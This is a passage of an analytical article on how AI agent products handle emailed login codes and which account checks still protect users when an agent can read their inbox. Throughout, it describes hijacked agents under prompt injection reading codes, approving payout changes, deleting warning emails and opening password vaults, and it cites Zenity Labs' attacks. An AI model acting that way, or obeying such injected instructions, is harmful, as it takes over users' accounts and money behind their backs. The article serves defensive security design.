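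The lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence. A login with a stolen code looks much like any other login, and the victim may blame a leaked password. Perplexity says it knows of no compromised data, which may be true, but it would not necessarily know if someone had used a code from a customer's Gmail to open an account at another company.

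## How agent products filter, request or fill in codes

The maker of an agent decides what the agent may do with a code, though it can't stop a malicious email from arriving. Current products follow at least five different policies, and OpenAI changed its policy several times between July and December 2026.

| Policy | Product | What happens to a code |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | Muse, Meta's personal agent | The email connector removes it before the agent sees the message |
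| Leave it to the user | ChatGPT Work | The user types it into a login form |
| Ask first | OpenAI's dots | The dot uses an emailed code if the user agrees, once or always |
| Read it | xAI's Grok Bot | The bot reads it in a connected mailbox |
| Fill it in unseen | Claude with 1Password | The password manager enters it without showing it to the model |

A product can follow more than one policy. For example, Muse removes codes from email, but 1Password can fill in codes for it from the user's vault.

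We can compare the policies by how likely an agent controlled by an attacker is to pass the code check when it already has the potter's session. This probability is the last term in the formula for passing two checks, P(second given first). If it is close to 100%, the code adds almost no protection against a hijacked agent, however well it keeps strangers out.

### Removing codes before the agent sees them

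Muse can read its user's email through a connector. According to 字母榜, Meta said at launch that the connector filters out one-time codes, password-reset links and login links so that the AI can't use them to get into the user's other accounts. As stated, this is the strictest of the five policies. A hijacked agent that reads mail only through such a connector has no codes to pass on, whichever computer the attacker used to request them.

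Any filter of this kind has to work roughly as follows:

1. The connector fetches a message and scans it before the agent receives anything.
2. The filter looks for a code, or for a link that would sign someone in or reset a password.
3. It removes the code or link, or holds back the whole message.
4. The agent receives whatever is left.

Step 2 is the difficult one. The filter uses the same clues as Nylas's code-fetching recipe, such as a six-digit number near the word "code", but its mistakes are more serious. A program that fetches codes can try again if it picks the wrong number, but a filter that misses a code has already exposed it. A cautious filter therefore removes too much. In the marketplace's message, it might remove both the code, 730518, and the 6402 at the end of the account number. The agent could then no longer tell the potter which bank account the message was about.

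Login links are harder to filter than numeric codes because many links for tracking a parcel or leaving a mailing list look like them. The filter has to classify links by the sender and the surrounding words.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 emails, 200 contain a code or a login link. A filter that judges 99% of each kind of message correctly catches 198 of these and misses two. It also removes text from 98 of the 9,800 ordinary emails, so about a third of the messages it alters are harmless. Users will notice missing text, such as order numbers, long before anyone notices the two missed messages, which gives the company a reason to loosen the filter.

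A service tends to send everyone the same email with different digits, so a filter that misses one of its codes will probably miss all of them. If the filter misses the format of one service in a hundred, and a user has accounts at forty services that accept emailed codes, the chance that codes from at least one of the forty get past the filter is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. An attacker who finds such a service can use it against every customer of the agent who has an account there.

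Likely gaps in a filter include codes in attachments, codes that mix letters and numbers, and messages in languages it handles badly. It is also likely to miss backup codes that people email to themselves under a subject line like "important", because nothing in the message suggests a login.

Even so, a filter that misses some codes has an advantage over an instruction telling the model to leave codes alone. An agent can't reveal a code that the filter kept from it, even if an attacker's email persuades it to reveal everything it has read.

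The filter applies only to email the agent reads through the connector. If the agent can also open a browser tab where the user is signed in to webmail, it sees the unfiltered page, including any codes. Whether it can do so depends on the browser. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser keeps its own separate state, while an extension for Chrome can use a person's existing profile, signed-in sessions and open tabs, which for many people include their email. Zenity Labs' attack on Claude in Chrome also ran inside the victim's browser, so a filter on a connector would not have stopped it.

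If the potter connects her mailbox to Muse and gives it no other way to read her mail, the marketplace's code stays independent of the session unless the filter fails. That is a good result but a less convenient one, because Muse can't finish a login that depends on an emailed code and she has to enter the code herself.

### Leaving the code to the user

OpenAI started with an even simpler policy for ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks in a cloud browser (one that runs on a remote computer). According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser worked only on public pages. It did not accept credentials, use password managers or sign in to websites, so it had no sign-in codes to handle.

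That changed on 25 August. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, ChatGPT now stops when it reaches a login page and shows a form where the user types the username, the password and, if the website requires one, the two-factor code. The August version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* adds that a separate AI model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and that the user can inspect the web address and a preview of the form. What the user types goes directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

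During login, the two factors are as independent as they were before agents existed. The agent has to wait for the user to copy the code from the email or authenticator app, so a correct code again shows that a person was there. The phishing check may also make login safer than it was before agents, because people have long typed codes into convincing fake websites.

After the user logs in, the session persists for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck points out that the session cookie is stored on a computer that keeps working after the user shuts the laptop. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, signed in to two websites on an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac without signing in again. A single code may therefore authorize whatever the agent does on a website days later. To end the session sooner, the user has to clear the website's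 data in ChatGPT's settings.

When logins last this long, step-up checks matter more because they are the only time the website requires proof of identity again. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm each booking and payment, but that confirmation goes to OpenAI, not to the website. If the marketplace emails a code to approve a payout change, how well the code protects the account depends on whether the agent has another way to read it.

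The agent could get access to the code in two obvious ways. The potter may have connected her mailbox to ChatGPT, which can combine information from connected apps with actions on websites. Or she may have signed in to her webmail in the cloud browser for an earlier task and forgotten about it. The cloud browser doesn't share tabs or cookies with her own computer, so she would have had to do one of these things herself. Once she has, the agent can get the code unless OpenAI's restrictions prevent it.

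The procedure is also tiresome. Voorhees couldn't get it to work in Safari on a Mac, ran into frozen windows and login panels that never appeared, and had to solve several CAPTCHAs by hand on one website. According to 字母榜, the companies' real problem is getting an AI to finish a whole job without calling the user back every few steps. An emailed code is one such interruption, so it makes sense that OpenAI's next product went further.

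### Asking once or always

On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot can keep making progress on a project between conversations. It may therefore reach a prompt for a one-time code while the user is asleep.

At first, dots did not use emailed codes. 字母榜 reports that in late September a user asked his dot to handle some travel arrangements. The login triggered an emailed code, which he had to enter himself even though he had given the dot access to his mailbox. The connector may have removed the code, as Muse's does, or the dot may have been able to read the code but declined to use it. The user would see the same thing in both cases, but in the second an attacker might persuade the dot to use the code.

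Since 8 November, a dot has been able to use login codes that arrive in a connected mailbox. James Sun, who works on the product at OpenAI, announced the change. The user gets a prompt and can allow the dot to use a code once or to fill in codes automatically from then on.

If the user chooses "once", a hijacked dot gets through only if she approves a request she didn't expect. If she would approve 5% of such requests (an invented figure), the last term of the formula is 5%. If she chooses "always", she is no longer asked, and the term rises to nearly 100%. She will probably make this choice during a harmless errand, because that is when she sees the prompt and finds it annoying.

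A user who clicks "always" when an agent asks to read a login code may be thinking only of the website in front of her, perhaps a shop that sells clay. If the permission covers every login code in her mailbox, it also applies to her marketplace account, her tax software and accounts she hasn't opened yet.

When Sun announced the feature, one user asked whether "always allow" could apply to a single website and account. 字母榜 reports no clear answer. Sun replied that the team was working on it, but the reply seems to concern a different request, for dots to work with password managers. OpenAI delivered that feature on 2 December. Until OpenAI says otherwise, it is safer to assume that "always" means every website.

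A separate setting controls which websites a dot may open. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the option "Always ask" makes the dot ask before it opens each new site. A user who keeps this option would still see a prompt before the dot first visited her bank, even if she had chosen "always" for codes, but she would see no prompt for a website she had already approved. The setting also doesn't help if a thief requests the code on another computer, because the dot can then read the email and send the digits out without opening the website.

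A limit would work better in the connector. It could withhold every code by default, as Muse's does, and release one only after the user has approved a particular website, and only from an email sent by that website. A hijacked dot could still misuse the released code, but it couldn't collect any others. This looks manageable to build, although the connector would still have to recognise codes, and some companies send email from addresses that don't match their websites.

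OpenAI also requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money", according to a company statement quoted by Xcelcor. If this rule works, it protects step-up checks better than a prompt about codes does, because the user carries out the action herself and can see what it is.

The potter's payout change is a borderline case. No money moves when a dot saves a new account number, but all her later earnings will go to that account. It is also unclear whether the November permission covers her code, because Sun announced it for login codes and hers confirms a payout change. The emails for the two kinds of code may differ by only a few words, though.

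A rule like this works only if the software recognises a sensitive action before the dot completes it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that the user can set and a separate check before dots act. The check should make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool both it and the dot. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that its defences reduce the risk from malicious instructions but "do not eliminate it".

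Many more people now face the choice between "once" and "always". On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots from its Pro subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan. According to OpenAI, dots have also been on by default in eligible company workspaces since 18 November unless an administrator opts out. An employee who connects a work mailbox and chooses "always" is deciding for the employer's accounts too, and the employer may never find out.

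### Treating the connection as permission

Grok Bot can read login codes in a user's connected Gmail or Outlook mailbox. 字母榜 mentions no separate prompt for each code, so connecting the mailbox may be the only decision the user makes. If so, an attacker who takes over the bot can get any code that arrives in the mailbox, and the last term of the formula is close to 100% from the first day.

There are reasonable arguments for not asking the user first. A user who connects a mailbox has agreed to let the agent read her mail, including any codes in it. Prompts also become less useful when people see too many of them. And if most users choose "always" when asked, a product that asks will behave much like one that doesn't.

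For example, suppose that 80 out of 100 users choose "always", and the other 20 would approve one unexpected request in twenty. An attacker who hijacked all 100 agents would get a code from 80 + 20 × 5% = 81 of them, compared with all 100 if the product never asked. The prompt would protect 19 of the 20 users who still see it and none of the 80 who chose "always".

I would still count the prompt as the better policy, if only

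 because it warns people. A user who sees a request for a code she didn't ask for learns that something is wrong. Someone who connected a mailbox to find old invoices, and never sees a prompt, may not realise that the bot can now sign in to other websites as her.

A user who wants an agent to handle email but not logins can connect it to a mailbox that none of her important accounts use for codes or password resets.

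### Filling in a code that the model never sees

When a password manager fills in a code, the code reaches the website without passing through the model. 1Password introduced this for Claude in July. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you*, reports that it needs the user's permission and that Claude never sees the secrets. In October, 1Password extended it to other companies' agents (Dent, 2026, *1Password will let you hand your data security over*). Muse can use it for saved usernames, passwords and codes.

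The potter could use it if her marketplace accepted codes from an authenticator app and she kept the seed in her 1Password vault. When Claude reached the code box, it would ask 1Password for the login. 1Password would ask her to approve, then compute the current code from the seed and enter it on the page. Claude would then continue in the account without receiving the code.

This keeps the code secret from the agent, so a malicious web page can't trick Claude into posting it, and the code doesn't end up in a chat history. It stays secret only if the agent can't open the vault itself. Zenity Labs got passwords out of 1Password by having Comet open the vault.

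But a code can be secret from an agent without being an independent check on it. If the agent can make the password manager enter the code at any time, it always passes the check, and the marketplace receives the same six correct digits. A code the agent knows can still be an independent check, as when the potter reads one out to her agent, which couldn't have got it without her.

| How the code gets to the website | Can a hijacked agent send the code to an outsider? | Can it pass the check without the user? |
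|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the mailbox and types the code | Yes | Yes |
| The password manager fills it in without asking | No | Yes |
| The password manager fills it in after the user approves | No | No |
| The user reads it out and the agent types it | Yes, until it expires | No |

Secrecy protects against an attacker who wants to use the code on another computer. It does nothing against an attacker who is content to work through the agent in the user's own session. For that attacker, all the protection comes from the approval:

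P(hijacked agent passes the check) = P(user approves the request)

The approval has to be something the agent can't supply, such as the fingerprint or face scan that Anthropic's version uses. A button on a page that the agent controls would not be enough.

The information shown to the user when she approves a login also matters. According to Xcelcor, a user with a dot and 1Password picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves it. Checking the address is a good defence against a request for the wrong website. If she has asked for help with her marketplace and 1Password shows her bank's address, she has an obvious reason to refuse.

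Showing the website's address in a request to fill in a code does little to stop a hijacked agent from taking the wrong action on the right website. If the agent is already working on a user's marketplace orders, it could start a payout change, and the request would show the address she expects. To use invented figures, she might approve 5% of a hijacked agent's requests with her fingerprint when they are for an unrelated website, but 90% when they are for the marketplace.

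Products also differ in how many approvals they require. Claude's user approves each request, while a dot's user approves the login and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. Vargas (2026) writes in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* that the protection for Claude's users also ends after login, when the AI starts to operate inside the account. Hiding the password and the code doesn't affect what the agent does next.

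A password manager can fill in only the codes it can compute. The potter's marketplace emails its codes, so 1Password can't fill them in, and an agent with access to her mailbox can still read them. If the marketplace also offers authenticator codes, she could switch to them and store the seed in her vault.

Storing the authenticator seed beside the password would be an improvement here, although it usually makes the two factors less independent. The code would come from a vault that the agent can use only with her approval, instead of a mailbox that it can read freely. Keeping the seed on a separate phone would be safer still. Switching to authenticator codes achieves little, though, if the marketplace lets anyone who can't produce one ask for an emailed code instead.

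None of this protects a secret that the user gives the agent directly. OpenAI advises people never to paste passwords or security codes into the conversation, and its login safeguards don't cover anything they do paste. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories. This hardly matters for a six-digit code, but the user would have no easy way to check whether the dot had kept a pasted seed or a list of backup codes.

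### A mailbox of the agent's own

An agent with its own email address doesn't need to read the user's inbox. Bell (2026), in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, explains that Muse users can give their agent specific messages this way without giving it access to the whole inbox. Grok Bot can also have its own mailbox and use it to register for services.

This is one of the safest arrangements for the user's existing accounts. The marketplace still sends its codes to the potter's own address, which the agent can't open. If she wants help with a supplier's invoice, she forwards that one email. She could also forward a code, but she would have to choose to do so each time.

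Accounts that the agent opens with its own address work differently. Say she asks it to register with a packaging supplier. The supplier emails a code to the agent's mailbox, and the agent enters it to open the account. From then on, the supplier treats whoever can read that mailbox as the owner and sends later codes, password-reset links and security warnings there.

As long as the agent works properly, she may never notice. But if she stops using it, or the company closes the mailbox, she can't open a reset link from the supplier, even though she may know the account exists and her own card may be paying for it. A hijacked agent could also change the account's password without any warning reaching her. The ChatGPT account that Grok Bot registered in October stopped working within half an hour, and any explanation would presumably have gone to the bot's address.

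A code doesn't work as a second factor against the agent in such an account, because the agent has everything the service might ask for. If an account holds money or customer records, the potter should register it with her own address, or at least add her address for recovery, and keep that mailbox disconnected from the agent.

The new address also gives attackers another way to reach the agent. The agent shares the address with every website where it registers, and some will leak or sell it. Unless the product restricts who can write to the mailbox, anyone with the address can send the agent hidden instructions. A connected personal inbox has the same weakness, but it also exposes the user's private mail and the codes for her other accounts. With a separate mailbox, an attacker whose injection succeeds starts with access only to the messages she forwarded, the accounts the agent opened,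 and whatever else she has allowed the agent to use.

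## Checks that still work when the agent can read the inbox

The marketplace can't see which agent the potter uses or how she has set it up, so it can't count on a filter or a prompt in that product. But it can choose its own check. To protect her from an agent that reads her inbox, the check must be impossible for the agent to complete without her, and it must show her exactly which action she is approving.

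Each property catches a different kind of unwanted change. If the agent has to ask her for a code, she learns that something sensitive is under way, which exposes a payout change she never requested. If she did request a change but the agent got the account number wrong, being asked for a code won't surprise her, and she will catch the mistake only if she sees the number.

| | The agent can complete it alone | The agent needs the user |
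|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't show the action** | Bare digits sent by email | Bare digits texted to a phone the agent can't read |
| **Shows the action** | An emailed code with the new account number in the message | An approval on her phone that displays the new account number |

Suppose agents attempt 100 unwanted payout changes. Users never requested 50 of them, and the other 50 are changes users did request but with the wrong account number. If the code is emailed, all 100 succeed, even if the email shows the account number, because no person reads it. If the code goes to the user's phone without the account number, users might hand it over for 5 of the unrequested changes and 45 of those with a wrong number, so 50 succeed. If the phone also shows the account number, they might hand it over for 2 and 20, so 22 succeed. These figures are invented, and people in a hurry may well read less carefully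 than that.

### A plain code on a separate phone

The cheapest improvement is to text the code to a phone instead of emailing it. This works only for customers whose texts stay on the phone, and the marketplace can't tell who they are.

Adding the new account number to the text message takes almost no effort, but the server must also record which change the code belongs to. Otherwise a hijacked agent could request a code for the account the potter expects, get the code from her, and swap in another account number before pressing "Confirm".

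### Codes that work for only one action

Action binding closes that gap by tying a code to one exact action. EU payment law calls its version dynamic linking. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the 2018 regulation that also requires independent factors, sets four requirements for online payments:

- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
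- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The code the provider accepts must match the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one must void the code.

If a customer approves several payments together, the code has to cover the total and the named payees.

A simple calculation shows how a code can depend on the payment. Say the potter pays €250 to a clay supplier whose account ends in 3581. Her bank keeps three secret numbers (7,919, 613 and 271) and picks a fresh number, 84, for this payment. It multiplies and adds:

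7,919 × 3,581 + 613 × 250 + 271 × 84 = 28,533,953

The last six digits, 533953, are the code. If someone changes the payee to an account ending in 9917 after she has received it, the bank repeats the sum with the new payee:

7,919 × 9,917 + 613 × 250 + 271 × 84 = 78,708,737

The bank now expects 708737 and rejects 533953. The new number prevents an old code from working for a second, identical payment. If she pays the supplier another €250 next month and the bank picks 85, the code becomes 534224.

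Anyone who collected a few of these codes could work out the secret numbers, so a real bank would use a function such as HMAC, which authenticator apps also use. Changing the payee would then leave the six-digit code the same only about one time in a million. A service can also generate a random code, store it with the payment details and cancel it if those details change. The law does not require a particular method, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the possibilities.

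According to the European Banking Authority, dynamic linking applies to remote electronic payments. Its wording therefore doesn't cover a change of payout account, but the marketplace could still use the method by computing the code from the shop's identifier, the new account number and a number used only once.

None of this stops an agent that can read the code and chose the action itself. Suppose a hijacked agent asks the bank from the start to pay €250 to the account ending in 9917. The bank computes 708737 and emails it with the payee and the amount. The agent reads the message and enters the code, which is correct for that payment. Binding the code to the payment prevents the details from being swapped, but the agent didn't need to swap them. The requirement that the payer know the amount and the payee has failed, because only the agent read the email.

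Banks have some reason to leave payment details out of their messages. In *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, the European Banking Authority responds to a question about attackers intercepting texts. It allows texts but says a bank must protect the confidentiality and integrity of any payment details or authentication code they contain. That duty doesn't apply to a text that has a one-time password but no payment details or authentication code. The bank must still tell the payer the amount and payee somewhere, and if it does so only on a web page, the agent may see them instead of the payer.

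EU law is unlikely to exempt agents from strong authentication. The law firm Ashurst expects payments that an agent starts for a payer to need it. Payments that a merchant starts (merchant-initiated transactions, or MITs), such as a monthly subscription charge, can be made without it. But Berryman (2026) concludes in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase the customer asked an agent to make would not qualify under the Council's October position on the new regulation. A standing mandate given to the merchant itself still would. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) includes among its open questions how an agent's payment can meet the authentication rules in practice.

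### Typing the website's number into a phone

The code can also travel in the other direction, from the website to the phone:

1. The agent enters a new payout account, and the marketplace's page shows the number 58.
2. The marketplace sends a request to its app on the potter's phone.
3. The app displays the new account and asks for the number on the website.
4. She types 58, and the app confirms the change with a key stored on the phone.

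Reading the user's inbox no longer helps the agent, because nothing useful arrives there. The number on the page, 58, isn't really a secret, since the agent can see it, but the marketplace accepts it only from the phone the user registered.

Number matching is meant to stop people from approving login requests that a stranger started. If the app had only an "Approve" button, someone with a user's password could keep sending requests until she tapped it to make them stop. With number matching, she has to type a number, such as 58, that appears only on the stranger's computer. She would have to guess it, with a 1 in 100 chance if it has two digits, or the stranger would have to talk her into typing it.

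The number protects her much less against a hijacked agent in her own browser, because it appears on her screen. The agent could tell her to type 58 to see her March earnings. Her best protection then is the text in step 3. If the phone shows "Send all payouts to the account ending 9917", she can tell that the agent's explanation is false. The app has to get that text from the marketplace's server, and the text should include enough of the account number for her to compare it with her bank statement.

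An agent that can operate the phone, either by running on it or by controlling it from a laptop that mirrors the screen, can do all four steps. The app then needs something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the phone's sensor. A PIN is a poor substitute if the agent has seen the potter type it. Even a fingerprint proves only that she touched the sensor, so the app should show the account number when it asks for the fingerprint, not on an earlier screen the agent could skip.

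These checks don't help if the page also has a link saying "Can't use your phone? Email me a code", because a hijacked agent will click it and read the code from the inbox.

### Taking email away as a way in

A passkey or hardware key that needs a fingerprint or a touch also blocks an agent that can only access the inbox. But it usually confirms a login and doesn't show the user a specific payout change.

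OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that requires passkeys or security keys. It turns off passwords, emailed and texted codes, and recovery by email or text. OpenAI's reason is that an attacker who takes over someone's email or phone number could otherwise use it to get into their ChatGPT account. The agent that Zenity Labs hijacked used an emailed link to log in to an account at a different company. With a setting like this on that account, the agent could not have requested the link.

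OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* requires a user to have at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and to save a set of recovery keys. The setting also shortens sessions, but it doesn't stop an agent that is already working in an open one. Turning the setting off restores emailed codes, and OpenAI says the user "may" have to sign in securely first. That sign-in should be mandatory, because otherwise an agent in an open session could restore emailed codes and then use them to log in.

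### Delays and warnings

OpenAI makes anyone who enters a valid recovery key wait 48 hours before the account unlocks. The marketplace could likewise hold a new payout account for two days and warn the potter in the meantime. A delay lets the change go through unless she objects, so it protects her only if she finds out:

P(she stops it) = P(warning reaches her) × P(she reads it in time) × P(she sees it is wrong)

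With invented values of 90%, 80% and 75%, she stops 54% of wrong changes, the product of the three. If the warning goes to a mailbox where a hijacked agent can archive or delete messages, the agent can reduce the first value to zero, and then she stops none.

This can happen even if the agent hasn't been hijacked. If she has asked it to clear routine notices from her inbox, it may file "Your payout details have changed" with the shipping updates. A read-only connector can't delete anything, but someone who reads only the agent's summary may never open the warning. If the email has a "Yes, this was me" button, an agent with a browser can click it. The login alerts in OpenAI's setting also arrive by email, so they have the same weakness.

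The warning should therefore go out as a phone notification, a text or, for large sums, a letter. She should be able to cancel a change with one click, because a mistaken cancellation delays the change by a few days. Confirming it early by mistake could lose her a month's income, so that should require the full phone approval.

Delays work well for payouts, because the marketplace can hold the money or keep paying the old account in the meantime. They don't help with requests to show tax documents, because nobody can take back what the agent has already read, and delaying access would annoy honest customers.

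### A limited login for the agent

So far the marketplace has had to involve the potter because the session looks like hers no matter who is using it. It could instead give the agent its own credential. The potter would open her settings, create access for an agent, and allow it to read orders and answer customers. The marketplace would issue a token, which the agent would send with every request in place of her cookie.

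If the agent then asks for a payout change, the marketplace knows the request didn't come from her. It can refuse, or send an approval request to her phone. Its records also show which changes the agent made, and she can revoke the token without changing her password.

PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, plans rules that cover an agent's identity and the authority a customer delegates to it. So far, each service has to decide for itself what an agent may do.

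A limited token protects the potter only if the agent can't also act as her. An agent in her signed-in browser has her cookie and can bypass the token's limits. An agent with a token and access to her mailbox can ask the marketplace to reset her password, read the emailed link and sign in with all her rights, so the marketplace has to protect her own login with something outside the mailbox. It also has to separate permission to change the payout account from permission to change routine settings. If "manage shop settings" covers both, she may give the agent access to the payout account when she only wants it to update her opening hours.

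Making the token too strict is also risky. If it doesn't let the agent do the job she wants, she can open her browser and let the agent use her session, and the marketplace then has the same problem as before.

### Features that make codes easier for software

Browser and phone makers are trying to save people the trouble of finding and typing codes. Many potential users give up when they have to leave an app to look for one, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). But if an agent used to stop because it had to find and type the code, these features can also remove that obstacle.

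Gmail's "Copy code" button changes little, because an agent in a webmail tab can already read the digits. Apple went further with iOS 26. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the iPhone now looks for codes in notifications from any app, not only in texts and Apple's own Mail, and offers them above the keyboard. An agent that operates the phone's screen might then fill in a code from a mail app that the user never allowed it to open.

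With **WebOTP**, a website ends its text message with its own domain and the code, and the browser passes the code only to a page on that domain, so a fake website doesn't receive it. The Web Platform Incubator Community Group's *WebOTP API* requires the user to authorise the transfer. Google's Chrome for Developers site describes how this works across two devices. When the text arrives on an Android phone, the user presses "Submit" in a dialog there to verify the phone number on the computer, and the computer's browser then fills in the code.

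That dialog appears on the phone, so an agent driving the computer's browser still needs the potter to tap it. But the dialog is about verifying a phone number, not about a payout account, and a single tap gives her less time to think than copying six digits. The arrangement on Apple devices is weaker. With message syncing on, the text also reaches her Mac, and Safari offers the code when someone clicks the box, which an agent controlling the Mac could do.

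**OTP-Token** is a proposed email header, a labelled line sent with a message but never seen by most readers. It would contain the code and the website that accepts it. Nash expects browsers to use it much as WebOTP uses texts, though no email program reads it yet and the draft may never become a standard. *Origin-Bound One-Time Codes* (Wells and O'Connor, 2023), an earlier Apple proposal for a similar header, warns that untrusted parties can still intercept messages. The browser may refuse to fill in the code on the wrong website, but an agent that has read the email can type the code anywhere or post it in a comment.

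The header could also help keep codes from agents. If senders adopt it, an email connector could filter out the exact digits the header gives, instead of guessing which number is the code.

The **Email Verification API**, a browser feature, replaces the emailed code with a signed token from the user's webmail provider. Chrome began testing it on real websites this summer. The provider relies only on the browser's cookies as evidence that the user controls the address. Hardt and Goto (2026) removed an optional passkey step from the August draft of *Email Verification Protocol* because nobody had built it.

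Chrome for Developers' *Test the Email Verification Protocol with an origin trial* (2026) says that the user may be "a human or an agent", and suggests using the feature for logins and password recovery as well as newsletters. The example prompt in Goto and Hardt's *Email Verification API* names the website and offers "Allow" and "Deny". In Chrome's test version, the prompt appears only the first time someone uses an address. At first the user also had to pick the address from a list, but Chrome for Developers' *Email verification updates, August 2026* (2026) reports that typing or pasting it is now enough.

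Suppose the marketplace used this feature for payout changes, and the potter had already allowed it for her address. Her agent enters the address in her signed-in browser, Chrome gets the token, and the change goes through. A small notification appears on a screen she may not be watching, but she gets no email identifying the new account that she could find later. The feature is therefore a worse step-up check against the agent in that browser than the code it replaces.

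The token protects better against an attacker on another computer. A hijacked agent can copy a six-digit code and send it away, but the token works only for one website and includes a random value that the website gave to one particular form, so a thief who pasted it into another session would have the wrong value. An agent that reads mail through a connector but browses on a separate cloud computer can't get a token either, because that browser has no webmail session. But in both cases, Chrome advises websites to send their usual email if the token is missing, and the agent can read the code in that email. To gain this protection, a website would have to drop the fallback, which would shut out everyone who doesn't use a supported browser and webmail service.

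### Lockout, cost and people with one device

Services keep email as a fallback because people lose phones. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account for good, and its support staff can't reset the login. The setting is meant for people who accept that risk.

The risk depends on where the user keeps the backups. Suppose each of two security keys has a 3% chance of going missing in a year, and the printed recovery keys have a 10% chance. If the losses are unrelated, all three go missing for 9 users in 100,000 (3% × 3% × 10%). But if everyone keeps all three in one desk drawer, and a fire or burglary empties one drawer in 1,000, another 100 users in 100,000 lose all three. Backups, like authentication factors, have to be independent of each other so that a single event can't defeat them all.

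Security keys, texts, apps and the staff who help locked-out users all cost money. Stricter checks have been worth the cost in European payments, where the European Banking Authority's *EBA E-mail alert* (2025) reports, from a study with the European Central Bank, that strong authentication has helped to reduce fraud. The data end in 2024, however, so we can learn little from them about agents that read codes. Most websites have far less to lose than a bank, and a forum that emails a code before someone changes a profile picture would gain nothing from requiring approval on a phone.

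The marketplace should keep emailed codes for ordinary logins, but require a phone approval that shows the account number for the few actions that redirect money or give someone lasting access. It should not accept emailed codes as a fallback for those actions. If the potter loses her phone, she should have to wait several days to change her payouts, even if she can still open her email.

If a customer's only device is the phone that runs the agent, the marketplace can still ask for a fingerprint and show the account number on the approval screen, as long as the agent can't draw over that screen. A customer who can't use a fingerprint sensor, or who relies on software to operate the phone, may need someone they trust to approve the change.

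Some European banks have long issued small card readers with keypads to customers without a smartphone. To get a code for a payment, the customer types the payee's account number and the amount into the reader. The reader has no connection to the computer, so an agent can't operate it, and the customer has to enter the account number herself. She should copy it from the supplier's invoice, because the number on the computer screen may be one the agent put there.
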